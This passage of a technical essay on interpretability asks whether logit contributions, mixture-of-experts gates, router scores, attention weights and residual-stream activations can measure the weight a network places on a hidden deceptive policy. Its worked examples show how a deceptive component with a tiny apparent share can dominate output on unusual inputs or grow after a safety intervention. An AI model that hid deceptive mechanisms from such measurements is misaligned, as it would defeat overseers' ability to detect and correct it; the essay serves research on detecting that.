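If a token has a logit of 12 and one head supplies 1 of that, removing the head would lower the logit to 11 with a fixed scale. If the removal also shrinks the stream so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is 0.24 − 1.02 = −0.78. Other parts then seem to have replaced over a fifth of the head's contribution, although their outputs are unchanged. Rushing and Nanda tested for this shrinkage on a head of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. Setting the head's output to zero shrank the scale factor on all of those tokens, and replacing it with the head's output on an unrelated text did so on 91%.

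Contributions can also be negative, which makes it hard to turn them into shares. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the GPT-2 design and 46,080 components (single neurons and single attention channels), then counted how many components it takes to account for 90% of a prediction. The median was 53 when measured against the net sum, 11,974 against the positive contributions alone, and 23,971 against the total with signs ignored. Across 18 models, the contributions pushing away from the predicted token had a median total of seven times the net. Oskin prefers the net, and removing the components that rank highest on it changes predictions far more often than removing random ones. This supports using the ranking as a guide to which components matter, but a component's share of the net can't be its weight, because that share can be negative or exceed 100%.

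### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

Suppose that two parts, $A$ and $B$, contribute $a_t$ and $b_t$ to the logit of token $t$. On its own, $A$ would give the distribution $p^A_t$, proportional to $e^{a_t}$, and $B$ would give $p^B_t$, proportional to $e^{b_t}$. The network applies the softmax to the sum, and since $e^{a_t+b_t}=e^{a_t}e^{b_t}$, its output is

$$p_t=\frac{p^A_t\,p^B_t}{\sum_s p^A_s\,p^B_s}.$$

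Adding logits therefore multiplies the two distributions and rescales the result. A mixture would instead give $w\,p^A_t+(1-w)\,p^B_t$.

The two operations can produce quite different outputs. Let $A$ give three tokens the probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, while $B$ gives them 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. An equal mixture gives 0.305, 0.39 and 0.305. The normalized product gives the middle token 0.93, because each of the other two tokens has a low probability under either $A$ or $B$, which nearly eliminates it.

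Now take an honest part that favours compliance by 6 logits and a deceptive part that favours defection by 2. Alone, the honest part would defect with probability 0.25% and the deceptive part with probability 88%. The sum favours compliance by 4 logits, so the network defects with probability $1/(1+e^4)$, or 1.8%. A mixture of the same two distributions gives 1.8% as well if the deceptive part has a weight of 0.018. On this one input the descriptions are equivalent, but they come apart as soon as either part changes:

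| Change | Defection, summed logits | Defection, mixture with weight 0.018 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| honest part favours compliance by only 3 | 27% | 6.2% |
| honest part contributes nothing | 88% | 51% |
| deceptive part favours defection by 4 | 12% | 2.0% |
| deceptive part favours defection by 10 | 98% | 2.0% |

The 51% arises because a part that contributes no logits has an even distribution over the two acts, and the mixture still gives that distribution a weight of 0.982. Removing the honest hypothesis and rescaling the remaining weights would instead give 88%, the same as the sum. An experiment that only deletes the honest part may therefore not distinguish the two accounts. Weakening that part by half is more informative.

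The last two rows matter most for safety. In a mixture, a component with a weight of 0.018 can add at most 1.8 percentage points to the probability of any output, whatever probability it assigns to that output. Summed logits have no such limit, so a deceptive part that contributes little on ordinary inputs could contribute 10 logits on an unusual one and determine the output, without any change to the network's parameters.

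In Bayesian terms, a logit contribution behaves more like evidence about the right output than like the weight of a hypothesis. Adding 2 to the logit for defection multiplies its odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, just as an observation with that likelihood ratio would. Starting from even odds, one such contribution raises the probability to 88% and a second raises it to 98%. Weighting hypotheses would average their predictions instead, and the average of two 88% predictions is still 88%.

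A transformer can still compute a mixture despite the final addition. Later layers can read what earlier layers have added, and one of them might compute the logarithm of a weighted average and write it into the stream. The architecture therefore allows for the averages that Wurgaft and colleagues found in the outputs of small transformers. But the weights would then be somewhere in that computation, and attribution at the final step would not reveal them.

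### Two circuits with explicit weights

Multiplying a part's logits by a coefficient raises its distribution to that power before the multiplication. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, built the clearest model with coefficients of this kind. They wanted to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly while failing on new ones, and then, after much more training, gets the new ones right. Their explanation involves two circuits (their word for internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits): $G$, which generalises, and $M$, which memorises. The logit for answer $y$ on input $x$ is

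$$o^y(x)=w_G\,o^y_G(x)+w_M\,o^y_M(x).$$

In the simulation, each circuit is a fixed table. On training inputs, both circuits give the correct answer a logit of 1. On test inputs, $G$ still gives the correct answer a logit of 1, but $M$ gives that logit to a wrong answer. Gradient descent adjusts only the weights on the two circuits, which need not sum to one. Once the answers are right, larger logits always reduce the training loss, so without weight decay (a penalty on parameter size) both weights would grow indefinitely.

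The result depends on each circuit's efficiency, roughly the logit it produces per unit of parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared parameters). This ratio can change as a circuit grows, so Varma and colleagues scale all circuits to the same average logit and compare the norm $P_i$ that each one then needs. A circuit that needs a lower norm is more efficient. They assume that giving circuit $i$ the weight $w_i$ takes a norm of $w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i$, because multiplying all the parameters of a simple $\kappa$-layer network by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^\kappa$.

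If the circuits produce identical logits on the training data, the fit depends only on the sum of their weights. Weight decay then determines how they share that sum, through a penalty proportional to $\sum_i w_i^{2/\kappa}P_i^2$. There are two cases:

- If $\kappa\ge 2$, each further unit of weight on a circuit costs no more than the one before. The cheapest arrangement puts everything on the most efficient circuit, and the weaker circuit vanishes completely.
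- If $\kappa<2$, each further unit costs more than the one before, and the first sliver is almost free. Every circuit survives, with a weight proportional to $P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$.

The simulation of grokking used $\kappa=1.2$ and gave $M$ twice the norm of $G$, so $M$ should end with an eighth of $G$'s weight by the formula. With the same norms, $M$ would end with about 1/260,000 of $G$'s weight at $\kappa=1.8$ and none at $\kappa=2$. A deceptive circuit that needed extra norm to produce the same logits would also lose weight in this model, but how much would depend heavily on $\kappa$.

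These weights also affect predictions differently from posterior weights. Suppose $w_G$ is 8, $w_M$ is 1, and there are 113 possible answers. On a test input, the answer that $M$ favours gets a probability of 0.09%. The same answer would get 11% in a mixture that gave one ninth of the weight to a hypothesis certain of it.

### The critical dataset size

A generalising circuit $G$ needs no changes when new examples arrive, while a memorising circuit $M$ must store each of them. Varma and colleagues therefore expected $M$ to become less efficient as the training set grows and $G$ to stay the same, with a critical size at which the two are equally efficient. They tested this with one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible questions. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random labels. To isolate generalising, they trained networks on large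 datasets and checked that over 95% of the logits' norm came from the trigonometric method that networks are known to use for this task. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed more parameter norm to produce a given logit and the generalising networks did not, although the results for both varied a good deal between random starting points.

They also took networks that had already generalised and trained them further on small subsets of the data. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to near zero, and varying the strength of weight decay did not change this threshold. The theory had predicted both results, since the strength of weight decay does not affect which circuit is more efficient.

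Near the critical size, the theory allows a lasting balance between the circuits. Out of 200 training runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, called semi-grokking. One of these reached a test accuracy of 83%, which means that the right answer won on 83% of the test inputs. The simulated model can't produce such a score, because every test input there has the same two competing logits, so accuracy is 100% if $w_G$ exceeds $w_M$ and zero if it falls short. The balance in the trained network must therefore vary from input to input, and the 83% can't be read as a weight of 0.83 on the generalising circuit.

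In a real network, Varma and colleagues could not observe $w_G$ and $w_M$, so they attributed the part of the logits that fitted the trigonometric pattern to $G$ and the rest to $M$. The ratio between the two logits for the correct answer rose by six orders of magnitude as the dataset grew. They warn that the method probably overestimates $G$, because both circuits raise the logits of the same answers on training inputs and some of $M$'s contribution fits the trigonometric pattern. The same problem would arise with an honest and a deceptive mechanism that agree throughout training.

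The critical size was less definite than the theory suggests. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with some 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, and the theory does not explain why.

Later studies mostly keep the idea of a threshold but find more complicated behaviour around it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measured a data threshold in 12,000-parameter networks trained from many random starts, and treats the critical size as the threshold's mechanistic counterpart. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a race between the time needed to memorise and the time needed to generalise, and argues that gradient descent will not necessarily memorise the data even when the network has room to. *Slower Generalization, Faster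 Memorization* (2026) reports that, among the dataset sizes that permit generalising, it is fastest at an intermediate size. These results do not conflict with the weights in the theorem, which describe where training ends, not how fast it gets there.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) is a more serious challenge. It found that transformers follow identical reasoning paths whether or not they have grokked, and concluded that grokking only fits memorised facts into existing circuits. If so, there would be no pair of rival circuits to weigh. But the study examined models that reuse the same parameters across layers, so its conclusions may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

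More evidence is also needed before applying the two-circuit picture to large language models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation needs two distinct clusters of circuits with nothing in between, while a language model has many families of circuits that contribute different things.

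### A remembered fact against a fact in the prompt

Two identifiable mechanisms in a language model can favour different tokens. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Competition of Mechanisms*, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recalling the fact gives "Apple", and copying from the prompt gives "Google". On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small (a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters) favoured the copied token 96% of the time.

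Ortu and colleagues measured how much each attention head added to the logits of the copied token (such as "Google") and the true one (such as "Apple"), and took the difference. Several heads strongly favoured copying. Two heads in the last layers accounted for about 70% of the total contribution favouring the true token, and without them factual answers fell from 4.1% to 0.65%. These two heads attended to the copied token and lowered its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, but did little to raise the true token's logit. When they multiplied the heads' attention to the copied token by five, factual answers rose to 50%. Similar changes to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised its factual answers from 30% to 50%.

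No weight in a mixture would describe the effect of a head that works by suppression. This head changes which answer wins, and its contribution of −1.13, taken at face value, multiplies the odds of "Google" against "Apple" by 0.32. If it did nothing else, its distribution alone would be uniform over GPT-2's 50,000 tokens, except that "Google" would be about a third as likely as any other token. Giving that distribution a weight of 10% in a mixture would reduce the probabilities of "Google" and "Apple" by about 10% each and leave the odds between them unchanged.

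Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on both models, but found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met the stated condition that the model completes the fact correctly. The results also generalised poorly. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head contributed heavily to copying, but the contributions to the factual answer were spread over many heads. When they turned the second sentence into a question, so that the model could no longer finish it by repeating the first, the logit of the copied token dropped markedly. Changing the two GPT-2 heads had little effect for subjects that were rare in the original prompts. The measured strength of "the factual mechanism" thus depends on the wording, the subject and the model.

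Work on other tasks suggests that suppression may be unusual. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, made a similar comparison of heads using the capitals of countries. According to Ortu and colleagues, that study found more heads promoting the remembered fact, some of them in early layers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared each component's logit contributions between matched prompts and found that models mainly construct a representation of what the negated phrase means and only weakly suppress the negated word. Oskin looked at pairs of contexts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different predictions. The losing token usually had a positive net contribution, and the winner beat it by a median of three to five logits. He searched for circuits that specifically suppress a token and found none. The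 suppression in Ortu and colleagues' prompts may be a response to verbatim repetition.

### Later layers that compensate

A part's direct effect on a logit is measured in an intact network. An investigator can check it by removing the part and seeing whether the logit falls by the same amount, but it often falls by less. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of whichever token is currently most probable.

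Rushing and Nanda define this self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed part's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They measured self-repair for single heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. It occurred in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly, and on some tokens the logit rose after the removal. They give a rough figure of 30% for how much of a head's direct effect the change in the scale factor could make up for. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a prediction, the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of their combined contribution.

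A part may also contribute almost nothing until another part fails. GPT-2 small has three heads that supply the right name at the end of a sentence about two people, and eight known backup heads that take over if those three are missing. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the damage from removing each one alone, a random backup head ranked above a random other head with probability 0.60, barely better than chance. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised that probability to 0.94. A deceptive mechanism could likewise contribute almost nothing in every test of the intact network but contribute heavily after an intervention meant to make the network safer.

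Part of this apparent response may be present before anyone removes anything. Rushing and Nanda describe an early part that adds $x$ to a logit and a later part that reads the early part's output and adds $-0.7x$. Removing the early part also removes the later part's $-0.7x$, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The early part's contribution is therefore $x$ if one measures it directly and $0.3x$ if one measures it by removal, and both numbers are correct.

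Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They gradually varied the signal in those neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and similar components. The contributions changed almost linearly with the signal. For 68 components the slope was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons in proportion to their signal, even in the untouched model. If a component had switched on only after damage, its contribution would have stayed flat at first and then risen.

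This is good evidence for standing opposition in the components tested, but Ahmad and colleagues chose those components for their links to words for truth and falsity, and they used only one task. Their results are too narrow to overturn Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair probably has no single explanation. The two studies also differ about normalisation, which accounted for at most 4.5% of the effect in Ahmad and colleagues' audit. The difference may arise because they replaced a neuron's value with its value on the opposite statement, which need not shrink the residual stream as removing a component does.

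Their method also shows a problem with setting activations to zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about the verdict. Setting the neuron to 0 to remove its influence would instead inject four times the normal signal for "false", because 0 is 4 below the midpoint and 3 is only 1 below.

Compensation also affects how to read the 2 logits in favour of defection in the earlier example. They could come from a separate deceptive part, or from a late layer that has no policy of its own and cancels a third of the honest part's contribution. Both would give the same logits and a 1.8% probability of defection in the untouched network. Halving the honest part's contribution would raise that probability to 27% in the first case but only 12% in the second, because the late layer's contribution would halve too. Removing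 the honest part's contribution entirely would raise it to 88% in the first case and 50% in the second.

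## Read gate, router and attention weights

Contributions to the logits can be negative and have no fixed total. Some networks also compute numbers that look much more like weights. These numbers are never negative and usually sum to one, and the network multiplies the outputs of its parts by them. They are easy to read off, but whether one is the weight of a hypothesis depends on what the network does with it.

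### A gate that is a mixture weight

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, described a system whose gate is exactly a mixture weight. It has several small networks, the experts, which all receive the same input, and a gating network, which computes a score $s_i$ for each expert and applies a softmax. The resulting gates $g_i$ are positive and sum to one. In a classification task every expert gives each class a probability, and the system's output is

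$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,P_i(y\mid x).$$

Jacobs (2008), in *Mixtures-of-Experts*, a teaching handout, interprets $g_i$ as the prior probability that expert $i$ produces the answer on this input. Once the correct answer $y$ is known, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

$$h_i=\frac{g_i\,P_i(y\mid x)}{\sum_j g_j\,P_j(y\mid x)},$$

which is the responsibility of expert $i$ for that case. (The 1991 paper uses "responsibility" for the gate's own share, a source of some confusion since.)

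Suppose the gate gives expert A a weight of 0.9 and expert B a weight of 0.1, and the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B. The system's probability for the correct answer is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so B's responsibility is 0.08/0.26, or 0.31. In log-odds, B starts at −2.20 against A, and the likelihood ratio of 4 adds 1.39, giving −0.81.

In training, each expert learns from the case in proportion to its responsibility, and the gradient for the gate's score $s_i$ is $h_i-g_i$, which here is +0.21 for B and −0.21 for A. A single training step therefore moves the gate only part of the way towards the posterior, and the gate settles where $h_i$ and $g_i$ agree on average over the inputs it treats alike.

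At this resting point, the gate estimates how often each expert accounts for a case, not the probability that an expert is right in general. Suppose one expert always gives heads a probability of 0.9, another always gives it 0.1, and only the gate is trained, on 1,000 coin flips with 600 heads. The gate settles at 0.625 for the first expert, since 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. A Bayesian who assumed that one of the two experts had produced all the flips would add 200 ln 9 = 439 to the log-odds of the first and be practically certain of it. A gate of 0.01 on a deceptive expert would mean that the expert accounts for one case in a hundred, and more data of the same sort would not change that value.

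The system passes all five tests, with that qualification about the fourth. The experts' predictions are available separately, the gates sum to one, the output averages probabilities, and setting one gate to zero and rescaling the rest has the effect the formula predicts.

Naming the components also depends on how the experts were trained. An earlier version of the system trained the weighted sum of the experts' outputs to match the target. If two experts had gates of 0.5 each and the target was 10, outputs of 30 and −10 would match it exactly, although neither is a sensible prediction. Jacobs and colleagues noted that each expert must then cancel the error left by the others. They instead treated the gate as the probability of picking a single expert, so that every expert had to produce the whole answer.

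Their main experiment used recordings of four vowels, which form two overlapping pairs. Each expert could draw only a straight boundary. In one run, a single expert separated one pair, and two others shared the curved boundary between the vowels of the other pair. No single gate measured the system's "weight" on its method for that second pair. Most of the remaining experts had gates of practically zero on every input. A gate that low keeps an expert's behaviour out of the output, but it also leaves the expert with almost no responsibility for any case, so training hardly changes it.

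### A present-day router, step by step

In many current language models, a set of experts replaces the single MLP in a transformer layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then have more parameters without using them all for every token. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them for any one token. Each of its 61 layers has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, six of which are active per token.

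The router starts from the token's vector in the residual stream and computes a raw value $z$ for each expert. The 1991 gate passed such values through a softmax, so one expert's share could rise only if the others' combined share fell. DeepSeek-V4 computes $\sqrt{\ln(1+e^{z})}$ for each expert separately, so all the scores can rise together and they fail the second test. Dividing them by their total would fix this, but the fourth test is harder to satisfy. In a softmax, adding 6.80 to one expert's value multiplies its odds against every other expert by 900, as evidence with that likelihood ratio would. In DeepSeek-V4, raising $z$ from 0 to 6.80 only triples the score.

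In the first three layers, a fixed rule assigns experts by the token alone, so the word "bank" gets the same experts in a novel as in a company's accounts. These choices do not respond to contextual evidence about who is writing or what task the model is performing.

Elsewhere, the router keeps the six highest-ranked experts and drops the other 378. A Bayesian sets a hypothesis's probability to exactly zero only if the hypothesis gave zero probability to something that happened. An expert's weight becomes zero when it falls from sixth place to seventh, so selection fails the fourth test as well. Selection also complicates the fifth test, because if an investigator removes one of the top six experts before selection, the seventh takes its place, and the experiment measures the effect of swapping experts. The shared expert processes every token regardless of the router, and the routed shares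 don't include its contribution.

The layer then adds the experts' outputs together. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write the routed output as

$$\mathbf{y}=\sum_e g_e\sum_i a_{e,i}\,\mathbf{w}_{e,i},$$

where $a_{e,i}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ and $\mathbf{w}_{e,i}$ is the vector that this neuron writes. The result is a vector, so there is no distribution over next tokens that one could call the expert's prediction. That fails the first test. It fails the third too, because the layer averages no probabilities and whatever survives to the end of the network adds up as logits. The design is closer to the blend that Jacobs and colleagues abandoned, in which an expert can specialise in correcting the others. And with six routed experts in each of 61 layers, every token comes with 366 gates,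 which no rule combines into a single weight.

Finally, routers need load balancing, because they may otherwise send most tokens to a few experts and waste the rest. Developers therefore give each expert a bias that rises when the expert is underused and falls when it is overused. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), this bias affects which experts the router selects but is not used as an affinity weight. DeepSeek-V4 adjusts it at a rate of 0.001 and adds a slight penalty for imbalance within a sequence. With such a bias, an expert with a score of 0.50 and a bias of 0.02 is selected over one with a score of 0.51 and no bias. This fails the fourth test in a different way, since no reasoner would raise the probability of a hypothesis because it had gone unused. Whenever the training loss suddenly jumped, DeepSeek's engineers also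 temporarily used an earlier version of the network to select experts, so the selection did not depend on the current parameters.

### How a gate of 0.1 can decide the output

Suppose that the last layer of a model selects two experts, with gates of 0.9 and 0.1, and that nothing else affects the output. Before gating, the first expert's vector favours compliance over defection by 2 logits, and the second expert's much larger vector favours defection by 40. Multiplying by the gates leaves 1.8 logits for compliance and 4 for defection, so the network defects with probability $1/(1+e^{-2.2})$, or 90%.

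Setting the small gate to zero reduces defection from 90% to 14%, which shows that the gates are not mixture weights. If they were, the defection rate would start at 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 1.00, or 21%, and removing the component with a weight of 0.1 would reduce it to 12%.

Zhou and colleagues take account of this by measuring a neuron's importance as the product of its expert's gate, the neuron's activation and the length of the vector it writes. That product leaves out the vector's direction, and a long vector may have no effect on the choice between compliance and defection. Large values inside experts are also a practical problem. DeepSeek found that sudden jumps in the training loss were consistently tied to outliers in the expert layers, and limited certain values inside the experts to suppress the outliers.

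A layer can compute the same function with different gate values. If the gates need not sum to one, dividing an expert's gate by ten and multiplying the expert's output vectors by ten leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. Whether the gate is 0.1 or 0.01 then depends on the scale that training happened to produce.

### Subjects, refusals and experts

A gate could still be useful as an indicator. If an expert's gate rose whenever the model followed a certain policy, an investigator could watch the gate for signs of that policy without claiming that it measured the policy's share.

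Routers provide some information about subject matter. Zhou and colleagues ran text on mathematics, medicine, code and other domains through six models and ranked the neurons by importance. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top 6.25% of neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. Experts that held a disproportionate number of a domain's neurons also tended to receive more of its tokens. The typical correlation was 0.37–0.67, depending on the model, and fell to 0.16–0.38 after correcting for how often the router used each expert. Most experts serve several domains, so a high gate is at best a hint about the subject. What it hints at may also change during training, since the ranking of neurons kept changing during the main phase while the ranking of experts looked fairly stable.

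The evidence is weaker for behaviour related to safety. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) studied refusal in three open models by steering, or adding a chosen vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Expert-level steering recovered only part of the effect of steering a whole layer at the same place. The signals they found by steering also differed from those in the routing, and they concluded that refusal is spread unevenly over the network and has no single mechanism. *RASET* (2026) compared refusing and complying answers to the same requests and found that three models routed them to nearly the same experts.

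That last comparison bears on the fourth test. A page of refusal is strong evidence for a refusing policy and a page of compliance is strong evidence against one, so a weight on that policy should differ greatly between the two texts. The routing hardly differed. Router scores therefore do badly as a direct measure of a policy's weight, even in this easy case, though small differences spread over many layers might still carry information. Refusal is also an open behaviour, so neither study provides much evidence about a policy that a model conceals.

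### Attention weights as responsibilities

An attention head's shares also sum to one. At position $i$, the head outputs the weighted average $\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$ of the value vectors, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Formally, this looks like the 1991 system, with positions in the text as the experts. Two papers from December 2025 examine how far the resemblance goes.

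Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive how training changes the weights. If $s_{ij}$ is the score behind $\alpha_{ij}$ and $L$ the loss, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}=\alpha_{ij}\,(b_{ij}-\bar b_i).$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the rate at which extra attention to position $j$ would increase the loss, and $\bar b_i$ is the attention-weighted average of these rates. Gradient descent raises the score of a position whose rate is below this average. Each value vector receives an error signal from every position that attends to it, in proportion to the attention. Agarwal and colleagues compare this with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting mixture models, which alternates between computing responsibilities and updating each component in proportion to them.

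The gate of the 1991 system follows a rule of the same shape. Writing $\bar P$ for the system's probability of the correct answer, one can rearrange its gradient as

$$h_i-g_i=g_i\left(\frac{P_i}{\bar P}-1\right).$$

In both cases a weight is multiplied by an advantage over the average. For the gate, this advantage is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the expert predicted the answer than the whole system did, while for attention it is usefulness to the rest of the network. A value vector can be useful because it cancels another head's error, and this would raise its attention weight without making any hypothesis more probable.

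Agarwal and colleagues derive exact gradient formulas, but they describe the link with expectation–maximisation as an analogy that is "structural rather than variational", because no likelihood over the values is maximised. They use "Bayesian inference" to mean inference about the task at hand from the text, not a posterior over a network's parameters. Their experiments used a single attention head. On sequences of eight symbols, a schedule modelled on expectation–maximisation needed about 430 steps to reach the loss that ordinary training reached in 1,000. The schedule gave the values ten times the learning rate of the ordinary run and did not lower any other rate, so larger steps may explain part of the gain.

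The other paper asks when the correspondence is exact. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, considers objectives of the form

$$L=\log\sum_j e^{-d_j},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j}=-\frac{e^{-d_j}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}.$$

If $e^{-d_j}$ is the likelihood of the data under component $j$, up to a common factor, and all components have equal priors, the fraction on the right is the responsibility of $j$. Oursland says this identity is old, and the new claim is that ordinary training objectives already have this form. For a language model, though, the components in the final loss are the tokens of the vocabulary, and their responsibilities are the output probabilities. A responsibility of 0.01 there means the model gives a token a 1% chance of coming next.

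Oursland arrives at the same usefulness rule as Agarwal and colleagues for a softmax inside the network, such as attention, and agrees that the full probabilistic interpretation applies only at the loss. The claims also concern only training, so they do not explain how a trained network updates its beliefs as it processes input.

Even if the analogy were perfect, it would give the wrong kind of weight for studying deception, because the components are positions in the text. If a head gives 1% of its attention to a sentence about the developers being away, that 1% is the weight of the sentence, not of a policy of misbehaving in their absence. A head also computes its weights before the next token arrives, so they correspond to the gate $g_i$ in the 1991 system, not the posterior $h_i$.

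### Induction heads that blend estimators

If attention weights were responsibilities for a single source, attention spread over many positions would express doubt about which one was the source. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, July 2026) gives a different reason for the spread. The paper studied induction heads, circuits of two attention layers that search the text for an earlier match to the current context and copy what came next. It allowed for partial matches, whereas previous analyses had mostly looked at heads that attend only to exact ones.

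The sequences come from Markov chains in which the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens. The first layer of the circuit collects the preceding tokens at every position. The second layer compares them with the current context. If a position's preceding tokens match the context in $m$ of the $k$ places, that position gets attention proportional to $e^{\beta m}$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly attention concentrates on better matches. The predicted probability of each token is the total attention on positions where that token came next.

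Let $k$ and $\beta$ both be 2. Suppose the text contains one exact match, followed by X. Four other positions match in one place and are followed by Y, and ten match in neither place and are followed by Z. The exact match has an unnormalized weight of 54.6, each partial match 7.4 and each of the others 1. The circuit then predicts X with probability 0.58, Y with 0.31 and Z with 0.11. With a very large $\beta$, the probability of X would be close to 1.

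D'Angelo and colleagues prove that this prediction is also a mixture of estimators. One uses only exact matches, the next pools all positions that match in a given place, and the last uses every position. The weight of the estimator that requires $i$ matching places is

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\gamma^i K_i}{\sum_j\gamma^j K_j},\qquad \gamma=e^{\beta}-1,$$

where $K_i$ counts the matches available to it. In the example, $K_2$ is 1 and $K_0$ is 15. $K_1$ is 6, because the exact match counts once for each of its two places. The weights come to 0.43, 0.41 and 0.16.

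The head puts 58% of its attention on the exact match, but the exact-match estimator has a weight of 0.43 because the exact match also contributes to the less demanding estimators. An attention share gives a mixture weight only once the components are defined.

In the constructed model, which outputs probabilities directly, these weights pass the first three tests but fail the fourth, because $K_i$ counts matching contexts and does not depend on how well each estimator has predicted so far. The exact-match estimator would get the same weight in two texts with the same match counts, even if it had predicted very well in one and very badly in the other.

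D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of five symbols with $k=2$. In one task, contexts that shared their most recent token tended to have similar continuations. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned the predicted circuit and spread their attention over exact and partial matches. A hand-built version with only two adjustable numbers predicted as well as the trained networks. Spreading attention makes sense here because exact matches are rare and similar contexts are informative. The network is estimating one set of probabilities from limited data, so its spread-out attention need not reflect doubt between rival hypotheses. The experiment doesn't show whether heads in large language models behave the same way on ordinary text.

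In another task, different contexts had nothing in common, and each sequence began with a fixed marker. The trained heads divided their attention between exact matches and the marker, and came close to the best possible predictor. That predictor starts with a count of one for each of the five symbols, so after $n$ exact matches the marker should get $5/(n+5)$ of the attention, which is half after five matches and 5% after 95. The head's attention weights are part of a Bayesian calculation, but the marker's share is the influence the prior still has on the estimate, not the posterior probability of any hypothesis.

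## Measure activation magnitudes

A gate scales the output of one part of a network, while the residual stream collects the outputs of all the parts. A direction in the stream may correspond to a concept, with a vector that extends further in that direction carrying more of the concept. If deception had such a direction, how far the stream extends along it would be another candidate for the weight of a deceptive hypothesis. This candidate deserves attention because, in one kind of experiment, the numbers researchers recover from the stream are very close to true posterior probabilities.

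### Beliefs about a hidden process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it randomly stays in its state or moves to another, and emits a token with probabilities that depend on the states. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state.

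Their main example has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the most likely token for the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each other token with probability 0.075.

Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees an A. State 1, whose favourite letter is A, now has a probability of 0.85, and the other two have 0.075 each. If the next letter is a B, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 for states 1, 2 and 3. If it is another A, they are 0.975, 0.013 and 0.013. To predict the next letter, the observer averages over the states. State 1 leads to an A with probability 0.77 and each of the others with 0.11, so after A and B the probability of an A is 0.36 × 0.77 + 0.64 × 0.11, or 0.35.

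Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues looked for this fractal in a transformer that had a residual stream of 64 numbers and was trained only to predict the next letter. They fitted a linear map to estimate each probability as a fixed weighted sum of the 64 numbers plus a constant, and the estimates formed the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the data worked about as well on the remaining 80%. When they shuffled which beliefs were paired with which sequences, every estimate collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

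The network also kept information that it did not need for its next prediction. A second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Different beliefs about the current state of this process can lead to the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations followed the distances between beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.95) much more closely than the distances between next-bit predictions (0.31). No single layer held the full set of beliefs, so Shai and colleagues had to combine all the layers to recover it. Someone who looks for a posterior in only one layer may therefore miss one that is spread across several.

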